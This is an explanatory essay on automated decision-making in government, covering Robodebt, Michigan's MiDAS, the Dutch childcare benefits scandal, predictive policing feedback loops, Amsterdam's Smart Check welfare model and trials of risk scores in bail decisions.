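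*'Inhumane' wait for victims* (Bennett, 2026) found that courts had listed 29 trials for as late as 2030. The Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales told reporters that, because of delays, victims had lost their jobs and marriages and some had become ill. Defendants suffer too, especially those who wait in jail and turn out to be innocent. Delay also makes verdicts less reliable, because witnesses forget what they saw.

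Courts with too many cases often hurry. According to a federal appeals court in *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), the county's bail hearings before its settlement generally lasted seconds, and officials told defendants not to speak. The 23-year-old could not have mentioned the time in custody at such a hearing, so replacing the hearing with a program would have taken away very little.

However, faster decisions would not clear most of these backlogs. In the second quarter of 2026, a quarter of Crown Court trials did not go ahead on the planned day, often because a witness or prisoner didn't arrive or equipment failed. India's law minister also mentioned complicated facts and the need for lawyers and witnesses to cooperate as causes of delay.

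### Where a program saves time

Speed is easiest to defend when a decision is only a calculation, such as the standard compensation for a late flight. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, identifies consistency as another advantage in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025). An official who decides immigration or welfare claims cannot check each decision against all the earlier ones, but a program can apply the same rules every time. He warns that the program may be too rigid for somebody with unusual circumstances.

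Careful measurements of the time saved are scarce. Canada's immigration department uses a statistical model to sort applications for visitor visas. The model can find a routine applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision. The department reported in 2022 that it assessed these applications 87 per cent faster. In Buenos Aires, prosecutors use a program called Prometea to draft legal opinions. A 2020 study for the Inter-American Development Bank reported that 1,000 housing cases took 45 days with the program and 174 without it. These figures don't measure the quality of the decisions.

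A fast program can be worth using even if it makes more mistakes than officials. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit and badly need it. Officials take 12 weeks to decide and wrongly refuse 50 of them. A program answers the same day but wrongly refuses 70. If those 70 people can appeal to an official who decides within 12 weeks, 930 people get their money at once and the other 70 wait no longer than they would have without the program. But if nobody hears appeals, the program leaves 20 more people without money they are entitled to than officials would.

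In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), Pasquale considers an agency that offers people more or quicker benefits if they give up their right to appeal. He imagines a state that pays disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a program search their social media for signs that they can work and agree not to appeal if it ends their benefits. He thinks courts should refuse to accept such bargains. He would guarantee both a human decision and an appeal in all but the simplest cases.

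The argument for keeping the appeal is strong, because people who need money urgently may agree to almost anything. Requiring a human to make the first decision is harder to justify, because in the example it would make 930 people wait 12 weeks for money the program would have paid immediately.

### The same mistake every time

Suppose an agency reviews the benefits of 100,000 people once a year. If officials decide 5 per cent of cases wrongly, they make 5,000 mistakes a year. A program with the same error rate also makes 5,000 a year, but its mistakes affect different people.

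If officials get 5 per cent of claims wrong each year and their mistakes are independent, a given claimant has about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of suffering at least one mistake in five years, and about a one in 3 million chance (0.05⁵) of suffering one every year. If a program is instead wrong about every seasonal worker and nobody else, and seasonal workers make up 5 per cent of the 100,000 claimants, the same 5,000 people lose money every year.

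Both methods produce 25,000 mistakes in total, but the program's probably do more harm. A family with a little money saved may manage after one lost payment, but not after five. Rerunning the program also wouldn't correct any of the first year's 5,000 errors, whereas a check by another official, who makes independent mistakes at the same rate, would leave only about 250.

Officials do not make fully independent mistakes, because they share training manuals and prejudices. Many of New York's bail judges, for example, seem to have relied too much on the current charge. So the difference between officials and a program is partly one of degree. A program's repeated mistake is also easier to correct, because one change to the code fixes it everywhere, while an agency with a thousand careless officials has to retrain all of them.

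In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider the moral side of this problem, mainly in decisions such as hiring and lending. An employer who rejects someone for a poor reason does not necessarily wrong that person, who can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same program, the same poor reason can exclude the applicant from much of the job market. Creel and Hellman think this widespread exclusion without good reason is what makes arbitrary algorithms wrong. Making the program more consistent would not help, because it already treats the applicant the same way everywhere. They suggest adding some randomness so that the same people are not always rejected.

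A welfare claimant is in a worse position than a job applicant because the claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, point out that automation in tax and social security runs across a whole system, so one defect can violate many people's rights. Randomness would be a poor remedy because the law entitles each claimant to a particular amount, and spreading the errors around would only give the wrong amount to different people. It would be better to send disputed cases to someone who uses other evidence, such as payslips.

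### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Services Australia, which now pays those benefits, dates the pilot to early 2015. The scheme compared the income people reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office.

The law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, but an annual total does not show when the person earned the money. If people did not supply details such as payslips, the program divided their income evenly across the period their employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

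Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. The program divides their annual earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In this simplified version, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The program therefore calculates that the person was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

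A second person also earned A$26,000, but earned it all during 13 fortnights on benefits and hid it from the agency.

| | Honest claimant | Claimant who hid earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Actual income per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Income the program assumes per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$7,150 |
| Debt the program calculates | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

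The program cannot distinguish between these two people because it has only their annual income. It bills the honest one for money they don't owe and the dishonest one for less than they owe. The division is correct, but the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight is wrong for many students and casual workers. People with steady jobs would usually get an accurate result.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted both the claimant and the employer, according to extracts from the official inquiry in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Other extracts, which Self-Employed Australia published, show that under Robodebt the department treated tax data as its main evidence of income, even if neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed it. Unless claimants provided details that contradicted this data, the system would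 automatically record a debt, and the plan was to add a 10 per cent penalty.

The scheme produced about A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people, according to the Australian Senate's 2022 report *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that tribunals also repeatedly rejected debts that relied on averaging. The department neither appealed to a court that could settle the question nor changed the program, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The scheme had run for more than four years by November 2019, when the government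 conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful and stopped raising debts that way.

In July 2023 the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

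In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund the money it had collected, drop the remaining demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

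### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program to detect benefit fraud. The agency cut about a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated differences as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly over a longer period, so the worker seemed to have earned money in weeks when they had no job.

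The system then sent the claimant a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If a claimant did not answer, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

People had to repay the disputed benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $4,000 could owe $20,000, plus interest. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation that way. By then they had often missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

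Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. Later that year, almost two years after the launch, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. In December 2016 the agency reported its first review, which covered 22,427 of these cases and found mistakes in 93 per cent. Pasquale cites that error rate and reports that the system charged more than 40,000 people. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

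In the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Robert Charette (2018) reported figures from a later review. MiDAS had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. But 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate, and removing the program's power to decide alone would not have been enough to fix it.

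### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected costs and income, and corrects the amount later. Parents therefore get the money when they need it, but many later have to repay some of it. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded stricter checks.

From 2013 the tax office used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that having a nationality other than Dutch could raise the score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not tell them why a score was high. (Whether reviewers in general catch a machine's errors is a separate question.)

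The most damaging part came after officials found a problem. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves. If a year of childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, the parents owed the other €1,000. If they could prove they had paid only €900 of this, the tax office could demand the whole €9,000 back. Officials also classed many parents as deliberately or grossly at fault, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

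Human investigators also targeted whole groups of parents without relying on the model. In 2014, because they suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud, they stopped payments to hundreds of families who used it, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017. That year, an internal legal adviser warned that the tax office had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, and a parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020. The government resigned the next month, more than six years after the Eindhoven investigation began. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and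 the compensation scheme has since recognised many more.

### How much the programs were to blame

All three governments made people prove their innocence. An Australian might need payslips from several years earlier, and a Dutch parent needed proof of a full year's childcare costs. Someone in Michigan might not know there was anything to answer. In each country, officials or programs treated a missing reply or document as evidence against the person. But if honest people are as likely as dishonest ones to have lost an old payslip, a missing payslip is not evidence of dishonesty.

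People could appeal in all three places, but appeals did not stop the repeated errors. When one program applies the same rule to everybody, a successful appeal is evidence that thousands of similar decisions may also be wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the welfare agency alert senior officials to important tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal publish them. If Australia had done both earlier, other claimants could have used the first rulings against averaging, and officials would have found those rulings harder to ignore.

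The agencies had a financial reason not to look closely at their programs' decisions. The Australian government expected Robodebt to save about A$4.7 billion, but the Royal Commission calculated a net cost of about A$565 million, even before the second settlement. Michigan's unemployment agency kept the fraud penalties in its own fund. The Dutch tax office had to show that stricter checks recovered enough money to cover their cost. A false debt helps an agency meet such a target as long as the person pays, so the people running the program may count its mistakes as successes.

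Officials could have adopted all of these policies without a computer. Robodebt's central mistake was a division that a clerk could do on paper. According to Schneider, the Royal Commission found that officials knew from the start that the scheme conflicted with social security law. But the computer greatly increased the harm. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. They would also have phoned employers, who could have told them when a person had worked. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm.

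Automation probably contributed more to the harm in Michigan, because the program could turn an unanswered questionnaire into a finding of fraud with nobody involved. It contributed least to the Dutch scandal. The model helped choose whom to investigate, apparently unfairly, but people set the repayment policy, enforced it and upheld it in court.

The Royal Commission recommends that agencies tell people when a program makes decisions, explain in plain language how it works, and give them a clear way to seek review. It also says agencies should publish the program's rules so that independent experts can examine them, and suggests a public body to audit such systems.

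A much simpler check, a few phone calls about randomly chosen cases in the first week, could have exposed the Michigan errors. If 85 per cent of fraud findings are wrong, the chance that ten random ones are all correct is 0.15¹⁰, or less than one in 100 million. Rarer errors need a larger sample, but even at an error rate of 5 per cent, 60 random cases have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The agency would still need somebody with the power to stop the program and a reason to use it. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands had clear warnings for years and carried on.

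## How repeated predictions affect a community

When a program directs police patrols, officers record offences in the places it sends them, and the program uses those records to direct later patrols, so an early error can last or grow. A program that wrongly bills seasonal workers also repeats its mistake each year, but the bills do not make the next year's calculation worse.

### Patrols and the records they produce

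Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime. By chance, the police have recorded 10 offences in North and 9 in South. Each week a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the officers find two offences wherever they go. After ten weeks the records show 30 offences in North and 9 in South. Every entry is accurate, and the forecast seems right every week because officers do find crime in North, but they would have found just as much in South.

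The gap grows this steadily only if the whole patrol goes to the top district. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study a program that divides patrols in proportion to the records. They represent the records as an urn of coloured balls, here 10 red ones for North and 9 black ones for South. They draw a ball each day, and its colour determines which district the officer visits. They then put the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, add another of the same colour. They assume that officers find crime at each district's true rate and, at first, that residents report no crimes.

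If the districts have equal crime, North's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 9. The average is 53 per cent, but about a third of the time the share settles below 41 or above 64 per cent. Collecting more records in this way would never reveal that crime is equal in the districts.

Now suppose that officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to North and 11 per cent of visits to South. Dividing patrols by the amount of crime would give South about 52 per cent. But if x is North's current share of patrols, its expected share of new records is

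0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)),

which is less than x unless one district already has every patrol. If x is 50 per cent, for example, North produces only 47.6 per cent of new records. Its share therefore drifts down, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches zero.

The drift can take a very long time. If both districts start with ten records, then on the average path South reaches 90 per cent of the total only after more than 300 billion recorded offences. The drift is much faster when software discards old records, as real systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, deleting about 1 per cent of records a day. Based on estimates of drug use, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols and the runner-up the rest. Within 1,000 simulated days, the top area was getting nearly all of them.

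Calls from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers are patrolling. If calls and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives Oakland's top area about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 57. That error is small, but the calculation assumes that people in both areas call the police equally readily. The loop is probably more serious for drug offences than for burglaries, which victims usually report.

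Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90 per cent of patrols go to North, the software keeps only 10 per cent of the offences that officers discover there, and 90 per cent of those they discover in South. If the two districts have equal crime, they then add records at the same rate. The software keeps all calls from residents. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, the correction kept patrols close to the right shares, though with a lot of random variation. But the correction only accounts for how often officers visit a district. If they search more teenagers per hour in North, they will still record too much crime there.

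### Predictive policing in use

Forecasting where crime will happen has a reasonable basis because crime clusters in a few places. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes place-based prediction as an extension of hot spots policing, which sends officers to those places and has strong evidence behind it. Prediction software should therefore be compared with a simple map of past crimes rather than with random patrols.

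The best-known trial to find a benefit took place in Los Angeles. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no detectable effect. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, which sold the method. A later analysis of the trial found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested. However, it did not count stops that ended without an arrest, and the analysts may have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods as the algorithm.

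The research organisation RAND evaluated a predictive policing trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no significant fall in property crime. It also studied Chicago's list of people at high risk of involvement in shootings. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, built at least 23 predictive models. Wilding and Burgess obtained performance data for 13 of them, which they report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend. The force said it had never used that model. About three quarters of the people flagged by a model in its Offender Management App do offend, but that model misses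 two thirds of those who offend.

The force and Bristol City Council also scored children for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The police wanted to cover five council areas but could not get the other councils' data, so they began to rely on police records alone. One member of staff then noticed that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars. The council had stopped using the models by June 2023. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) reports that children at risk may have "slipped through the net". Reviewers could not find the models' source code or a list of their inputs, so it would now be hard to identify any such children.

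Several prediction programmes have ended, but others are still in use in 2026. Kent Police dropped PredPol because it was hard to show that it reduced crime, and Los Angeles and Chicago had dropped their systems by the end of 2020. Avon and Somerset still runs its offender app, and Bristol scores children for the risk of leaving school without work or further study. According to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, the British government opened a £75 million national centre for police AI in June 2026, and police in Sarasota, Florida, began a pilot of crime forecasting in February. Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage cites a report that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial records and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

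### When equal scores hide unequal histories

A score can be accurate and still reflect an unfair past. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that using such a score can be unjust because it treats unlike cases alike. Their example is a company that decides on mortgages by predicting who will default. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she had no reliable childcare nearby. A couple live in a district where lenders once refused loans because of the residents' race (redlining) and where the schools are still underfunded. The company's system treats these applicants the same as another who is just as likely to default but has had no such disadvantages.

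Fair procedures treat similar cases alike, but someone has to decide which similarities matter. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think past and present injustice matters, so the company may have to offer the single mother and the couple better terms than the other applicant. Removing race from the data would not help. Even a district's average temperature might help predict default, since redlined areas tend to be hotter, with more paving and fewer trees.

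Part of the argument fits the threshold formula for bail. If a refusal would harm the single mother more than the advantaged applicant, a false positive is worse in her case, and her threshold should be higher even though their risk is the same. The formula does not cover the rest of the argument, which is about why her risk is high and what society owes her for that.

A human loan officer with the same file could easily make the same mistake. The file shows gaps in employment but not the lack of childcare. The officer would have to ask about the gaps, as the magistrate must ask the 23-year-old about the missed court dates, and might then disregard the answer. So the objection applies to anyone who decides from records alone. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that their argument extends beyond algorithms. They want people who use scores to look for the causes of a high risk and for options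 other than approval or refusal.

They think only humans can make these moral judgements for now. But a legislature could make some of them in advance. For instance, it could require better terms for people from redlined districts, and a fixed-rule program would apply that rule more evenly than a hundred loan officers. The rule would not help the single mother unless she lived in one of those districts. Somebody would also have to pay for the better terms, which raises Jorgensen's question about sharing burdens fairly.

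### Better predictions or more help

Governments also use predictions to offer help. From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin scored pupils on their risk of dropping out of high school, using more than 40 facts, including race, family income and test results. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the scores ranked pupils well. Almost 97 per cent of pupils rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those rated high risk.

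It is less clear whether the scores helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the line between two risk categories, who were otherwise very similar. Being in the higher-risk category seemed to raise a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, but the plausible range ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. One possible reason is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. The state advised them to start with high-risk pupils, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not tell them how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help pupils received.

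Wisconsin may not have needed to score pupils individually. Its school districts are so segregated by income and race that most of what can be predicted about dropping out can be predicted from a pupil's school and district. Five schools account for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that choosing pupils by school and district alone would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using individual scores. They assume that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying the calculation to places as different as New York City.

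Targeting whole schools would also avoid labelling each child. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin write that it felt wrong for their skin colour to count towards a "high risk" rating.

An agency with money to spend can improve its predictions or reach more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, began the formal study of this choice. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply it to an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need. They define

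prediction-access ratio = gain from reaching more people / gain from better prediction.

The gain is the increase in the share of needy people whom the agency finds. The ratio compares the gain from increasing the share of the population the agency can interview with the gain from an equal increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions explain. If the ratio is 3, adding interviews is the better investment as long as it costs less than three times as much as improving the predictions.

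In their mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 when predictions are moderately good and there are no more interviews than people in need. Most such programmes operate under these conditions. Better prediction matters most when an agency can predict almost nothing or when its predictions are already nearly perfect.

They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15 per cent of unemployment spells lasted over a year, and the model's R² was 0.15, which is typical for such predictions. The table scales their results to 1,000 new jobseekers, of whom 150 will be out of work for more than a year.

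| People interviewed | Long-term unemployed found with the model | Found by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 15 |
| 250 | 84 | 38 |
| 400 | about 113 | 60 |

The model is much better than chance, but even with 250 interviews the agency misses 66 of the 150. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only 1 to 8 per cent worse than the complex model, so a few extra interviews could make up the difference.

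These results assume that an unnecessary interview harms nobody. They therefore give no reason to stop more drivers or investigate more people for fraud.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare office started designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Normally a caseworker reads each application for benefits and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to do the caseworker's first review, so that investigators could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

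The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Its developers left out gender and nationality and chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. They trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in them.

No model could satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so Amsterdam chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that in the first test, on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. The city then retrained it, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to Western applicants whose applications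 had. This removed most of the gap, and in 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications.

| Who checked the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Retrained model, in tests | Men |
| Retrained model, in the live pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Some of this reversal could be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model treated both groups alike.

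Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

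In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on consultants. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own tests had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to them was also a choice. He has a point, and a model that was clearly more accurate than the caseworkers and no more biased would have been worth keeping. But the pilot did not clearly show that Smart Check was more accurate, so the city had little reason to accept the risk of discrimination.

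### Who can speak for the people affected

Amsterdam had consulted the people it planned to score. Its Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the council told the city to stop the project. It considered the use of age discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers continued the project after removing age and some other data.

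Citizen participation changed the model, and the page on openresearch.amsterdam calls its role crucial. But the council had objected to building the model at all, and the project ended only after the pilot produced worrying results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Strong feelings are understandable in people who face the investigations, and they do not weaken the argument about the 3 per cent.

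Still, 15 people cannot speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, who may disagree. Taxpayers also have an interest in preventing fraud, just as burglary victims may want the extra patrols that their neighbours resent. An elected council can weigh these interests, but Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start.

Asking each person for consent would not solve the problem. Someone who needs money for rent cannot freely refuse a check required to get it, and one resident cannot consent to patrols on behalf of a whole street. Liberty's *Predictive policing* reports that the database in Bristol held data on over 90 per cent of the population. Officials there relied on legal powers to share data. Gary Davies, who led the work, argued that asking for consent would give a false impression, because the authorities had to keep the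 records anyway. The council later added an opt-out to its tax letters. Government reviewers commented that being legal does not make a practice legitimate.

A city could instead seek collective consent by asking the people it plans to score whether it should build the model, before it spends any money. If they refuse, elected councillors could overrule them only in a public vote, with reasons, and would have to vote again once they had results from a pilot. People would also need to know what information the government holds about them. A Dutch welfare recipient quoted in Kersing (2026) wants access to every file and note.

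People may accept one use of their data and reject another. Davies recalled that Bristol residents did not mind officials using data to support them but did not want it used against them. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check and opposed it, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Some people might still object to the city searching their records for this purpose.

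## What changes when a person reviews the machine's advice

Amsterdam planned to have a human investigator look into every application that Smart Check flagged. Governments often defend a program by pointing to a person like this, who reviews its output and has the power to change it.

Human review is meant to let the person and the machine correct each other. In the invented county, the 23-year-old's 6 points lead the machine to recommend detention, but a magistrate can reject that advice once she hears about the time in custody. The same magistrate might want to jail a defendant she finds insolent, then reconsider when she sees a very low score.

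Review can fail in two ways. The magistrate may accept bad advice, for example by seeing the 6 and never asking about the missed dates, or she may reject good advice and jail the insolent defendant anyway. The first failure can reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should have led to a different decision.

A simple calculation shows how selective a reviewer has to be. Suppose that a share e of the advice is wrong, and that the reviewer departs from a share c of the wrong advice and a share s of the right advice. If there are only two options and all mistakes are equally bad, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

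c / s > (1 − e) / e.

To improve on a program whose advice is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to depart from wrong advice as from right advice. If 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, she must be more than 19 times as likely. So the more accurate the program is, the harder it is to improve on.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) introduced the first field experiment that randomly varied whether a judge received a risk score. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim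 data on 1,891 cases from the experiment.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond when the advice was cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail when the advice was a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that seeing the machine's score raised judges' agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. Judges who saw the score followed it 70 per cent of the time, and those who had not seen it still made the choice it advised about 70 per cent of the time.

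Nobody knows how the people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers could not count needless uses of cash bail directly. They could still compare the two groups, because random assignment had made them alike. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges without the advice gave signature bonds to 60 of those 80, they required cash needlessly from 20. If judges with the advice gave signature bonds to 63, they required cash needlessly from 17. The researchers can count the 60 and the 63, and the difference is three whether the true total is 80 or 85.

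The study found no significant change in either type of mistake, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

A null result in a trial of this size rules out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose defendants with a signature bond miss court in 15 per cent of cases. With about 945 cases in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 3 percentage points. The trial would probably have detected a fall from 15 to 10 per cent, but it could have missed a fall from 15 to 13. Violent crimes are rarer, so it could also have missed a fall from 5 to 3.5 per cent, a reduction of nearly a third.

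The advice also changed too few decisions to have much effect. If it changed six decisions in every 100, correcting four and making two wrong, there would be only two fewer mistakes. The trial therefore shows that these judges made little use of the advice, but it does not show what would happen if judges relied on it heavily.

Relying more on the PSA's recommendations might not have helped, since in this comparison they did worse than judges on their own. The recommendation was cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judges required it in only 25 per cent. The PSA's ranking of defendants may not be at fault, because a higher threshold would have produced fewer cash bail recommendations from the same scores. Replacing the judge with the language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested would also have led to worse decisions.

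### Which judges improve on the advice

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a score and a recommendation in every case. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. As in the New York study, they used more lenient judges' cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Because the release rates match, the comparison does not penalise a judge for being strict or lenient. The Wisconsin comparison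 did count the PSA's greater strictness against it, which may be why the algorithm looks better in this study.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 per cent did better. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, though this figure is imprecise.

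The better and worse judges overrode the advice about equally often, so a high rate of overrides is not a sign of careful review. They also used the facts behind the score in much the same way, and differed mainly in how they used everything else. Besides overrating out-of-state addresses, the worse judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number, though lacking one was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct either.

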